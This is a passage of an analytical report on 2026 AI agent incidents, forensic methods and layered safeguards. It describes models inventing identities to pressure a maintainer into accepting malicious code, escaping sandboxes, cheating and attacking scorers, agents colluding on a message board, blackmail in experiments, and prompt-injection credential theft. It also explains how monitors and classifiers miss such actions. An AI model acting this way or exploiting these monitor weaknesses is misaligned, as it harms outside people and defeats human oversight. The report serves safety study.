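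Mythos 5 did not behave well there either. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge by seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on July 28, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

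According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 acted this way in nine of its 43 runs, or 21 percent. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran without its cyber classifiers, did so in one of 35, or 3 percent. The other five models never did so in their 44 combined runs. If Mythos 5 and Sol had been equally likely to misbehave, chance would have produced a gap this large in Mythos 5's direction only about 2 percent of the time. That calculation assumes the runs were independent, but they were not entirely so, because one agent left instructions and accounts that later agents found and used. Still, the comparison suggests that the model mattered as well as the setup.

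The control is only partial because AISI's test had faults of its own. In some runs, a badly configured prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the intended scope. AISI also had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to use the internet only for downloads. But Mythos 5 also broke the limits in some runs where it had the instructions it needed, so an impossible task can't be the whole explanation. The incident also provides no evidence about Opus 4.7, which made a different kind of error in Anthropic's tests.

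From the start, AISI attributed the incident partly to the agent's persistence and partly to AISI's own choices about internet access, monitoring and prompts. It then announced tighter network controls, live monitoring that could block actions, and checks that every task could be solved by the intended route. Anthropic's August 31 list contains close equivalents of all three. AISI published its list only a week after discovering the incident, without first diagnosing it as purely operational. This makes it more likely that Anthropic would have adopted its containment measures whatever it concluded about alignment.

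The two lists differ most on training because AISI cannot retrain Claude. An organization chooses safeguards based on what it controls as well as what it thinks went wrong.

AISI went on to study the model's conduct alongside its containment work. AISI (2026) explains that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected, but that alignment still matters because people increasingly give models long tasks without supervision. AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) found that Mythos 5 frequently used invalid arguments to claim that its human targets were simulated. Other models did this too, though less often. Anthropic published its own analysis on the same day, October 23. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that the company described the invented identities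 as a severe form of dishonesty that it had not seen in any internal evaluation. The two teams shared findings as they worked, so their agreement supports the alignment diagnosis less strongly than agreement between independent investigations would have.

### Later models in a simulated version

For the September account, Anthropic also built a simulated capture-the-flag test that combined features of its own incidents and AISI's. It measured how often a model took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity, planting malicious software or breaking into a third party's system. Mythos 5 did so in 82 percent of 150 runs. The rate for two later models was lower, at 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1.

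Anthropic warns against taking these percentages literally. A second AI system ran each test and tried to draw out bad behavior, so the rates are probably higher than a fixed test would produce. Nobody knows how often real users create similar conditions. The models took severely harmful actions only after correctly deciding that something about the situation was fake, so it is unclear whether they would attack a real company.

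The results for older models make it less clear that the models improved. Opus 4.6 took a severely harmful action in 21 percent of runs and Opus 4.7 in 22 percent, somewhat less often than the two later models. On this test, Mythos 5 looks like an exception between generations that behaved roughly alike. The results were more encouraging on a separate test, in which models could finish ordinary coding work only by probing or breaking out of a sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59 percent of runs, Opus 5 in 15 percent and Mythos 5.1 in none, while the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried in 70 percent. Anthropic cautions that its method can't rank the models precisely, so the small differences between them may mean little.

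Even a real improvement would not show that the new diagnosis had caused it. Anthropic says that it had not closely tracked biased reasoning before it investigated these incidents, and it attributes its decline in newer models to training changes made for other reasons. Newer models may also behave better because they realize they are being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may partly explain why the still newer Opus 5.5 behaved better in their experiments, where models that suspected an alignment test generally did not attack.

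### The outside review

Anthropic has hired METR, the research group that also examined OpenAI's incident, to investigate all four break-ins. Their agreement, announced on September 9, covered an initial eight weeks and could be extended. It gives METR access to transcripts from outside the incident period and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information with METR.

METR had apparently not published a report on the break-ins by early December 2026, but it had published two other reports on Anthropic since the agreement. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, based their assessment only on the company's August risk report, and Anthropic had the right to veto the review's publication. The other report, dated November 5, examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. It is separate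 from the investigation of the hacking incidents, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

METR has access to employees, so it could help establish when staff proposed the new tests and the additional alignment training, which the public accounts don't make clear. The change in diagnosis would explain even less of the final list of safeguards if staff had already planned these measures in July, and more if they proposed them only after finding that Mythos 5's stated beliefs were unreliable.

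## How can investigators tell which cause was at work?

Investigators can usually tell from logs and settings whether a boundary failed, and an account's history can reveal what its user wanted. Telling a misaligned model from a mistaken one is harder because both can take the same action. Anthropic revised its diagnosis of Claude Mythos 5's break-in largely because of experiments on the model.

The essay *If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?* calls this kind of inquiry "model forensics". Its example is a model that deletes the code monitoring it. If the model was confused, perhaps while trying to make a program run faster, a simple filter that blocks destructive commands until a user approves them should be enough. If the model meant to escape oversight, it would find a way around the filter, so the developer would need stronger and more expensive measures.

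The same question arises when a person asks a model for something harmful, as in the GTG-1002 campaign. In such cases, Anthropic wants to know whether the model failed to recognize the harm or recognized it and went ahead.

### Why behavior does not reveal the motive

The essay lists ten cases in which alarming behavior turned out to have a more innocent explanation. In one of them, Hopman and colleagues studied models that blackmail people who threaten to delete them. The prompt had told each model to consider what its situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. Without that instruction, Claude Opus 4.1's blackmail rate fell from 86 to 18 percent. The instruction therefore accounts for most of the behavior, and a developer can easily delete it. But a model that still blackmails people in 18 percent of runs needs another safeguard as well. The ten cases were also chosen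 to prove a point, so they can't be used to estimate how often alarming behavior is innocent.

*Model Incrimination*, the research paper behind the essay, tests a two-step method in six practice environments. Investigators first read the model's chain of thought for possible motives. They then change the environment to see which motive correctly predicts what the model does.

In one environment, Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open-weight model, had to add an automatic error check to a software library and then save a file to the project. The library was already full of errors, so the new check blocked the save. Kimi could either fix all the errors or break its instructions by bypassing the check. It bypassed the check in 13 percent of runs. Its reasoning often included remarks that fixing the errors would be a lot of work.

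Kimi took fewer shortcuts when there were fewer errors, as expected if it was avoiding tedious work. If it had misunderstood the task, it should sometimes have answered that someone else in the same position ought to leave the errors alone, but it never gave that answer. The researchers then let Kimi choose how much of its work a reviewer would examine. If it was trying to hide its cheating, it should have chosen a narrow review more often after cheating, but it didn't.

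The investigators concluded that the laziness was real and that they had no substantial evidence that Kimi knew it was going against the user's wishes. The second conclusion is weaker. Kimi may have suspected a test, or failed to see that a narrow review would protect it.

Kimi was not confused about the task and, as far as anyone could tell, was not working against its overseers, so it fits neither side of the essay's opening example. A check that it could not skip might well be enough. The choice of safeguard depends on whether the model would try to defeat it, and investigators can sometimes test that directly by adding the safeguard and running the model again.

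### Four methods and their weaknesses

Anthropic used four methods to investigate its own incidents. The first was to read the chain of thought, which is the richest source of ideas about motive, but models do not write down everything that affects their decisions. Järviniemi and colleagues add that reasoning text comes from the model under suspicion and is hard to verify.

The second method is to stop a copy of the run partway through and question the model, though the wording of the question affects the answer. When Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.7 whether it had authorization to access the real company's system, the model said yes in 75 percent of samples. When then asked who had granted the authorization and whether it covered a real company, the model conceded every time that it did not have permission. These answers show what a model can work out when someone raises the subject, which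 may not be what it considered during the attack.

Resampling relies less on the model's own account. Investigators return to a point in the transcript, edit the evidence and run the model again many times. For the wholesaler's agent, they could change the folder's label from "our supplier login" to "technician's password, do not use". An agent that had relied on the label should now stop, while one that uses any password it finds should log in as before. But edits can look artificial, and in the reruns a language model usually simulates outside systems' responses. Any earlier misconduct also stays in the transcript, so the model may simply continue the pattern.

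The fourth method is to inspect the model's internal activity. One of Anthropic's tools, a natural language autoencoder, turns that activity into a paragraph of ordinary text, which sometimes includes fabricated details. Another produces only a list of single words, each scored by how closely the activity resembles the activity that usually precedes that word.

Anthropic trusts reasoning text and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. Its July diagnosis shows the risk of this, since it relied on what the models had said they believed. Resampling at least measures what a model does. Anthropic is also most confident in results that compare one condition with another, because an error in the automated grading would tend to affect both conditions.

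All of this requires the full transcript and a copy of the files as they stood at the time. Investigators can't restore an outside website to its earlier state. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) notes, citing earlier work, that a model can make a different decision each time it runs. A single rerun therefore proves little, and most of the results below are rates over many reruns.

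### What the experiments on Mythos 5 favor

During its incident, Mythos 5 mostly reasoned that the internet it had reached was simulated. Anthropic later showed separate copies of the model each piece of output from the run, without the surrounding context, and asked whether it came from a real system. The copies judged 79 percent of the output to be evidence of a real system. In the original run, Mythos 5 clearly reached that conclusion in only about 1 percent of its actions. It described the output as part of a simulation in 72 percent and did not address whether it was real in the rest. The comparison exaggerates the gap because only the copies were asked, but Mythos 5 still took a position in most of its actions, and that position was usually wrong.

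The model had some excuse for believing its surroundings were simulated, since Anthropic's prompt told it that it had no internet access. Suppose the prompt made it 99 percent sure of this, and each piece of evidence was three times as likely to appear on the real internet as in a simulation. After five independent pieces, the odds would be 243 to 99 in favor of the real internet. The actual evidence is less independent, because a good simulation would fake many details at once. Still, over nearly 1,900 actions, Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether its surroundings were real.

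The invalid arguments that Järviniemi and colleagues found are another reason to doubt that this was an honest mistake. The researchers asked several models whether the software maintainer whom Mythos 5 had attacked was a real person, and identified 15 types of invalid argument in the answers. For example, Mythos 5 often argued that the maintainer must be simulated because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers have such files too. Every invalid argument supported the conclusion that let the attack continue. Mythos 5 also used more of them than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability is a poor explanation.

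A developer would do better to run a monitor both with and without access to the model's reasoning. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50 percent when it could not, which favors judging the evidence without the model's interpretation of it. But withholding the reasoning would have been harmful in the case of Anthropic's internal research model, because the monitor caught that incident only because the model had written about the harm it was causing.

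Anthropic next made the signs of a real internet more obvious and reran Mythos 5 from the point where it was about to commit to uploading its malicious package. The model said its target might be real in about 88 percent of reruns, up from about 11 percent. Yet it acted outside its sandbox in about 45 percent of reruns with or without the extra evidence. Because better information about its surroundings had no clear effect on the model's actions, the result favors retraining and outside barriers over more informative environments.

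Only an unambiguous statement made a large difference. When Anthropic added a line to a tool's output saying that the host was live on the public internet and was not a replica, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22 percent of reruns it looked for a simulated place to upload it instead. Software that tests each sandbox for internet access and ends the run if it finds any would be more useful than such a line, because anyone who knew enough to write the line would already have known about the configuration error and could have disconnected the network.

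AISI's experiments suggest that even plain statements can fail to stop an attack. When a long task exceeds the amount of text a model can handle, software replaces the earlier history with a summary. Järviniemi and colleagues edited the summary from their incident, adding up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the internet was real. Mythos 5 continued its attack in all 25 reruns with all 16 clarifications. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25. With so few reruns, the true rate with that section could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 31 percent.

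The two teams' results may differ because Anthropic put its statement in the newest output, while AISI's clarifications were part of a long summary. AISI also let the model continue for up to 50 turns, which gave it more time to return to the attack.

When AISI asked whether the attack would harm a real person, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly after only about four clarifications. It had the relevant knowledge but did not act on it. A developer who tested the model only by asking it questions would have missed the problem, so this result favors alignment training and testing during long tasks with tools. Five other models showed a similar gap between answers and actions, though for some of them the gap nearly disappeared when AISI changed the question.

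The timing of an instruction mattered too. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. When the reminder was the last thing Mythos 5 had read, the model stopped at once in 90 percent of reruns. The rate fell to 55 percent after the model had taken one more turn, and to 40 percent after three. This favors having the surrounding software repeat the reminder before each risky action, or using a block that works whether or not the model heeds a reminder. Instructions at the start of a task may still help by preventing the model from forming the plan at all.

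There is also a case for stepping in early. When Anthropic paused the run shortly after Mythos 5 had settled on its plan, up to 88 percent of the model's answers acknowledged a possible effect on the real world. By action 250, the share had fallen to about 15 percent, long before the model managed to publish the package at around action 1,400. A person or program that asked for a justification at the start would therefore have had a better chance of an honest answer.

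The other models in Anthropic's incidents responded to different things. Opus 4.7 acted against the real company in about 69 percent of unmodified reruns, and evidence that the company was real did not change that rate. A banner saying that access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23 percent, and the remaining cases were mostly harmless reading. A firm note from the operator reduced it to zero, which favors clear limits in the prompt as a safeguard.

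Giving the internal research model a way to quit worked best. When Anthropic told it that it could end a broken task without penalty, it quit in every rerun within four turns of finding that its target had shut down. This option takes very little to provide, and it would also have helped in the January incident, when a version of Opus 4.6 had no working way to quit.

Anthropic also ran a limited version of the test that the forensics essay implies, by blocking the models' actions and watching what they did next. Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the company. Mythos 5 often tried to get around the block, but only with simple variations, which the software also blocked. A simple block might therefore be enough for Opus 4.7, while Mythos 5 would need one that could withstand repeated attempts.

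It is unclear whether Mythos 5 knew that it was on the real internet. Anthropic found signs that "this is real" in the model's internal activity during 19 percent of the 234 actions in which it referred to a simulation, but considers this evidence weak. It found no evidence that the model was aware of being dishonest. The forensics essay counts an act as misalignment only if the model knew that it was violating the user's intent, so whether Mythos 5 meets that definition is still undecided. It does meet Shah and colleagues' broader definition, which also covers learned tendencies that a model cannot put into words. The resampling results are useful under either definition because they show which interventions stopped the model.

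Motives can matter even when a model does no harm. AISI ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and counted how often they tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 tried in 60 percent of runs, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 never did. As reasons for not trying, GPT-5.5 mainly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning, whereas Opus 5.5 mainly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. If those reasons are accurate, preventing attacks by GPT-5.5 depends more on access controls, which a more capable successor might get past.

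### Sorting the factors without choosing one

Investigators can look for the factors that contributed to an incident before deciding whether it was misalignment or a mistake. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes three types. System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training data. Contextual factors come from the situation, such as malicious instructions hidden in a web page. Cognitive factors are errors in how the agent handled the task, such as misunderstanding a request. The paper recommends that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and details of the agent's tools so that investigators can tell which factors were present.

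Mythos 5's break-in involves all three factors. Anthropic had left the early alignment environments out of its training, the prompt was false and the network was open, and the model misread the evidence. Each factor suggests a repair, and the repairs are compatible. Listing all three is a better starting point than choosing a single label, and it would have made Anthropic's July account less one-sided. But the misreading would presumably count as a cognitive factor whether it was honest confusion or biased reasoning, so investigators would still need experiments to decide between retraining the model and giving it clearer information.

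### The outside investigation at OpenAI

In late July 2026, METR called for independent investigations of serious AI incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to establish what the agents did and why, then trace those motives to training. They would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. The most thorough investigations would also retrain models without parts of that data to see whether the behavior disappears. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months. It had already documented 44 incidents at major developers in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

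METR and Redwood Research's investigation at OpenAI was much narrower. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt had about 1,300 transcripts with complete reasoning text and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board, and they spoke with nine researchers. OpenAI limited them to seven questions about the period from June 26 to July 13. They could not examine how the behavior had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances.

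The investigators found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked, although early accounts described the attack as an attempt to steal test solutions. The agents' universal cheat already gave them the flags for their tasks, but they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version made no such check, so submitting the flags would have been enough. The attack therefore resulted partly from a mistaken belief. Correcting that belief might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but the agents would then have cheated successfully and unnoticed.

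The investigators found that agents realized the attack was out of scope and unethical, and joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating. Of the 533 agents already established on the board when the attack began, more than 90 percent quickly took part. Some agents had also sabotaged their own chances of success to gather information for others. These findings favor measures that do not depend on telling agents what is allowed, such as cutting off communication between sandboxes and removing impossible tasks. They also give OpenAI a reason to re-examine how it trains agents to work together, a question the investigators could not pursue. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

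A serious weakness in the evidence on motive is that copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, did most of the reading. The three investigators delegated it because there were more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of words long. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators did not catch Sol lying, but they were not confident they would have noticed if it had.

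The investigators also could not run the main model, because OpenAI had restricted access to it. This ruled out the kind of resampling that Anthropic and AISI did on Mythos 5. The findings on motive therefore rest mostly on what the agents wrote, the kind of evidence that misled Anthropic in July.

Critics objected to all these limits, and some refused to call the investigation independent. OpenAI had chosen the dates, could remove non-public information from the report and could decline to invite the investigators back. The report answers part of this criticism. OpenAI gave the investigators two further visits and much more data when they pointed out gaps, and they state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, but no payment.

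They also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. Disclosing this helps readers weigh the findings, but it doesn't remove the conflict. The critics' best point is about the excluded questions, because outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI's changes to training address the cause without knowing how the behavior arose in training.

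### Acting before the cause is clear

In October 2026 OpenAI reported misbehavior by its agents that it could not satisfactorily explain. A developer in that position still has to decide what to do with the model, and the most likely explanation isn't always the right one to act on.

Suppose a simple block imposes a loss of 1 unit and works only if the model was confused. Stronger measures impose a loss of 10 and work in either case, and a successful act of subversion would cause a loss of 100. If there is a 20 percent chance that the model meant to subvert its overseers, relying on the block has an expected loss of 21, about twice that of the stronger measures. The block is better only if that chance is below 9 percent. The developer should therefore adopt the stronger measures first, even though confusion is four times as likely, and relax them if an investigation brings the chance below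 that threshold.

The forensics essay points out that a developer has many options between doing nothing and withdrawing a model. The developer can monitor the model more strictly, even if that makes it less useful, or give its safety team more staff and computing power. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful behavior in tests as important evidence of misalignment even when the model writes that it is in a simulation, since Mythos 5 wrote the same while attacking a real person.

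Emergency measures can also make the cause harder to find. Locking away the main model removed an immediate danger, but OpenAI told METR and Redwood that its own researchers could not use the model either. A developer could avoid this by keeping one copy in an environment with no outside connections, where a few investigators could still resample it.

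## Does defense in depth make the diagnosis unnecessary?

A developer that adopts strong safeguards before it knows the cause of an incident could also choose never to look for the cause. It could guard against misuse, misalignment, mistakes and security failures together, and count on at least one safeguard to stop the next incident. Engineers call this defense in depth, which means using several safeguards so that harm occurs only if all of them fail.

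### The case for skipping the diagnosis

In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk that drew on his research at OpenAI, Ngo (2024) proposed dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment. He argued that as AI systems become agents, people will misuse them mainly by giving them tasks to carry out on their own. In his view, a model already pursuing a criminal's goal looks much like one pursuing a bad goal of its own, and the two cases differ only in how the task began.

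Ngo then paired up technical problems from the two sides. Monitoring a model's behavior takes much the same infrastructure as monitoring its users. A model that hides bad goals until the right moment resembles one with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that somebody planted, because in both cases researchers look for rare inputs that completely change the model's behavior. When one AI sends another a hidden message that makes it misbehave, that is a version of jailbreaking, in which a person words a request to get around a model's refusals. The Hugging Face attack, nearly two years later, fits this last comparison quite well, since notes from some agents drew others into it.

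Some security specialists reason similarly. Days before the Hugging Face attack, Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, published advice for security leaders, which the research firm Forrester quotes. He wrote that an agent drifting from its user's intent is "indistinguishable from an insider attack." A security team that can't tell the two apart needs defenses that work against both.

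OpenAI's response to the attack followed this logic. Its plan had four parts (security and containment, monitoring, alignment, and incident response), and OpenAI worked on all of them together. The incident response part comes closest to Ngo's view. OpenAI had found that agents' behavior doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, so it is writing rules that base the response on severity. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour. If the staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, even if nobody has identified the cause.

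Anthropic similarly used one set of measures for incidents that may have had different causes. In October 2026, it disclosed that its agents had tried to break into or interfere with US government websites during tests. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* describes two cases. Claude Haiku 4.5, told to perform example tasks on random web pages, filled in a police tip form with an invented sighting related to an unsolved homicide. Claude Mythos 5 requested an access token from a state agency's website so that it could collect data without paying the fee. The first could well be a mistake, while the second looks more like misalignment. Anthropic responded to such cases by dropping some tests that used live websites, moving others offline, restricting its web tools and building software to detect and block this kind of behavior.

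Ngo's comparisons are more convincing for detection than for repair. A company that discovers a planted backdoor has to find out who had access to its training data, but if the model developed the same behavior on its own, the company has to examine the rewards used in training. Account bans and identity checks are meant to address the beginning of the task, which Ngo considers less important.

Ngo suggests thinking in terms of a "misaligned coalition", a group of humans and AIs that tries to grab power illegitimately. He says defenders usually don't need to know who is in charge within the coalition, but he thinks it matters a great deal what kind of group it is. If terrorists are the main biological threat, releasing powerful models openly looks dangerous, but if the threat comes from governments, which will have such models anyway, open release might even help the defenders.

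### What the missing safeguards would have done

The models in the 2026 break-ins ran without the safeguards that OpenAI and Anthropic use in their products. Both companies later tested what those safeguards would have done.

Anthropic said on July 30 that its product guardrails would have blocked the behavior, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic's September tests of the three incidents it had studied in depth mostly support that claim. It found that the cyber classifiers of Claude Fable 5 and two later models would have blocked all three. But the classifiers triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, or word fragments, probably because the instructions described a hacking exercise. They would therefore have stopped the exercise before the model did anything wrong, and they would also have stopped any properly run exercise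 of the same kind.

Anthropic also scored the models' actions without the instructions. The classifiers still flagged more than 40 percent of turns in each incident, including many before the model had reached the internet. A single flag is enough to end a session, so this is better evidence that the classifiers would have stopped the attacks themselves.

Claude Code's auto mode, which checks each action an agent proposes before it runs, had more mixed results. It would have blocked 66 percent of Mythos 5's actions and 55 percent of Opus 4.7's, which Anthropic believes would have stopped both attacks. But it would have blocked only 7 percent of the internal research model's actions. That model's work looked unusually like an ordinary hacking exercise, and Anthropic had instructed the classifier not to block those. The live monitors that Anthropic built after learning of the incidents caught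 the behavior reliably, which is less surprising because Anthropic designed them to catch it.

OpenAI's tests produced similar results. The company found that its product prompts and software could cut attacks on infrastructure more than a hundredfold. It also tested auto-review, a mode of its coding product Codex in which a second model examines actions that need special permission. Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run tested. OpenAI calls both results preliminary. It also says its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

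These results support the case for skipping the diagnosis. A developer using these safeguards could have stopped most of the attacks without deciding whether a model was misaligned or mistaken. But the companies tested their own safeguards on incidents they already understood, and reported the results one safeguard at a time. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and OpenAI's staff had let the evaluation continue after the June 27 alert.

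### Which safeguards work for which causes

A safeguard makes the diagnosis less important only if it works against several causes. The ratings in this table are rough judgments based on the incidents of 2025 and 2026.

| Safeguard | Misuse | Misalignment | Mistake | Security failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account bans | Some help, until the user returns | None | None | Little, unless an intruder uses a known account |
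| Identity checks | Some help, less against stolen or borrowed identities | None | None | Little |
| Cyber classifiers | Strong for obvious attacks, weaker when a user splits up the task | Some help, since they block prohibited actions whoever wanted them | Some help | Some help, if they end the run before the model uses the gap |
| Live monitoring of actions | Some help | Strong, unless the model's reasoning misleads the monitor | Strong | Some help, by revealing that a boundary has failed |
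| Isolation | Little when the user has legitimate access | Strong for harm outside the boundary | Strong for harm outside the boundary | Strong, if the boundary has no gap of its own |
| Changes to training | Some help, though a more capable and obedient model can also serve attackers better | Strong if the repair works, but slow | Some help | Some help, by making the model less likely to use a gap |
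| Clear limits in the prompt | None when the attacker writes the prompt | Varies widely by model | Strong | Some help |

Monitoring and isolation help at least a little in every column, so they are the natural safeguards to start with for a developer that doesn't know the cause. Bans and identity checks are much more specialized. In the Hugging Face attack and in Anthropic's four incidents, the models were working on tests that their own developers had commissioned. Bans and identity checks are two of the main safeguards against another attacker like GTG-1002, but they would have done nothing in these incidents because there was no malicious customer to ban and no false identity to expose.

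Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* similarly considers three sources of risk (users, the model and outside attackers) and three places to apply a defense (the agent's environment, the model, and the outside content the agent can reach). Some environmental defenses work against all three. For example, if a password never enters the sandbox, the agent can't send it elsewhere, whether the risk comes from a dishonest user, an overeager model or an outside attacker.

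An internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026 shows why the diagnosis can matter. A researcher emailed an employee asking for help running a task and included a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt's routine setup steps included an instruction to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. The employee meant no harm, and Claude was following what appeared to be its user's instructions, so the case doesn't fit well as either misuse by the employee or ordinary misalignment. Anthropic concluded that only controls on the environment would have stopped the theft, such as blocking the outgoing connection or access to the credentials file.

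But isolation also misses some attacks. In another case, someone reported to Anthropic that a malicious file could make its Claude Cowork product send a user's documents to an attacker. The file contained hidden instructions and the attacker's API key. Claude uploaded the documents to the attacker's Anthropic account, and the network filter, working as designed, allowed it because Anthropic's servers were an approved destination. Anthropic fixed this by checking which account each request used as well as where it was going, but it first had to understand how the attack worked.

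### How much is a diagnosis worth?

Suppose the wholesaler whose agent copied the supplier's price list can't tell whether a dishonest employee or the agent's training caused the copying. Safeguard A, closer checks on who uses the agent and for what, would stop 80 percent of recurrences if the employee was the cause but only 10 percent if the training was. Safeguard B, retraining the agent, would stop 10 percent if the employee was the cause and 80 percent if the training was. The two causes are equally likely, and the wholesaler can afford only one safeguard.

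Either choice stops 45 percent of recurrences on average, halfway between 80 and 10. A correct diagnosis raises this to 80 percent, because the wholesaler can then buy the right safeguard. If it can afford both, it doesn't need a diagnosis, because together they stop 82 percent of recurrences whichever cause was at work, provided they fail independently. The better-suited safeguard stops 80 percent, and the other stops a tenth of the remaining 20 percent.

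With these invented numbers, a correct diagnosis adds 35 percentage points of protection for a wholesaler buying one safeguard, while a second safeguard adds 37. An investigation is therefore a reasonable alternative to the second safeguard if it costs less. Once both safeguards are in place, the diagnosis adds no further protection.

Real investigations are less reliable than this. If the wholesaler's investigators are right three times in four, following their advice stops 62.5 percent of recurrences on average. When they are wrong, the wholesaler has a safeguard that stops only 10 percent and may believe it has solved the problem. Anthropic's July diagnosis is a warning about this risk, although the company had promised several kinds of measures and so did not depend on the diagnosis being right.

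Assuming independence makes little difference here. If safeguard A stopped only recurrences that B would also have stopped, the two together would still stop 80 percent when the agent was the cause. Independence matters far more when several safeguards each work fairly well against the same cause, as they should in defense in depth.

### When safeguards fail together

If three layers each fail 10 percent of the time and their failures are independent, all three will fail together only 0.1 percent of the time. But suppose a fifth of each layer's failures come from something that defeats all three at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure and the shared fraction the beta factor. The shared cause defeats all three layers 2 percent of the time. The remaining failures rarely coincide and add only about 0.05 percentage points, so the total is about 2 percent, or 20 times the original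 estimate.

Adding a fourth layer with the same weakness would barely change that figure. Reducing the shared fraction from a fifth to a twentieth would lower it to about 0.6 percent, even if each layer still failed as often.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares seven methods of aligning AI against seven conditions that might make a method fail, to see whether the methods share weaknesses. Three of the methods fit easily into current training: feedback from humans, feedback from another AI, and supervision of a strong model by a weaker one. The paper rates all three as vulnerable to the same five conditions, including a model that learns early in training to fake good behavior. A developer that responds to misalignment by adding a second kind of feedback may therefore gain much less than a full extra layer of protection. The analysis is theoretical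 and its ratings are tentative, but it supports the view that a less reliable method can be worth more than a better one if it fails under different conditions from the methods already in use.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) directly measured how often safeguards that check an agent's actions fail together. It tested a set of 174 fixed rules and several AI judges on 560 actions that they should have blocked. Two of the judges each missed 10.5 percent. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed the same action 1.1 percent of the time, but both missed it 5.2 percent of the time. When one judge missed a dangerous action, the other missed it too about half the time.

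Combining the rules with one judge worked much better. The rules missed 13.4 percent on their own and the judge 10.5 percent, but together they missed only 1.3 percent, close to the 1.4 percent expected if their errors were independent. The rules look for patterns in the text and don't use a language model, which probably helps explain why they made different errors. Yang couldn't determine how much of the overlap between judges came from shared flaws and how much from some actions being hard to judge. Either way, a second judge adds little on the actions that the first one misses.

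Improving a layer can also be a waste of effort. Yang added a group of rules for cloud computing, and the rules by themselves then missed a fifth fewer dangerous actions, if referring an action to a human counts as a miss. But the new rules caught nothing that any combination of three judges had let through. A crude list of 50 patterns caught a few of the actions the judges had let through, even though it missed 86 percent of dangerous actions by itself. A company that tests its safeguards separately could therefore spend money on the wrong one.

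These results come from actions that nobody had designed to get past the safeguards, and near-independence on such familiar cases doesn't guarantee protection on new ones. An attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them. Even without an attacker, the rules missed 52.9 percent of dangerous actions in a collection from a field they had not been written for.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) supports the finding about AI judges. Its panel of nine provided about as much independent evidence as two judges would have. All nine were wrong on the same 5.1 percent of items, compared with less than 0.1 percent if their errors had been independent. The judges were classifying text, so the exact numbers may not apply to monitoring agents.

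Using judges from different companies may not make them much less correlated, but the evidence is mixed. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer were substantially more correlated than models from different developers. The second paper also found that more accurate models tend to make more similar errors, which is awkward for a developer that wants its most capable model to monitor the others.

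A monitor can also fail for the same reason as the model it watches. One of Anthropic's monitors missed an incident because it accepted the model's account of the situation. OpenAI recommends independent controls for preventing, detecting and limiting attacks. Yang's results suggest that OpenAI would gain more by combining AI monitors with fixed network limits than by adding more AI monitors.

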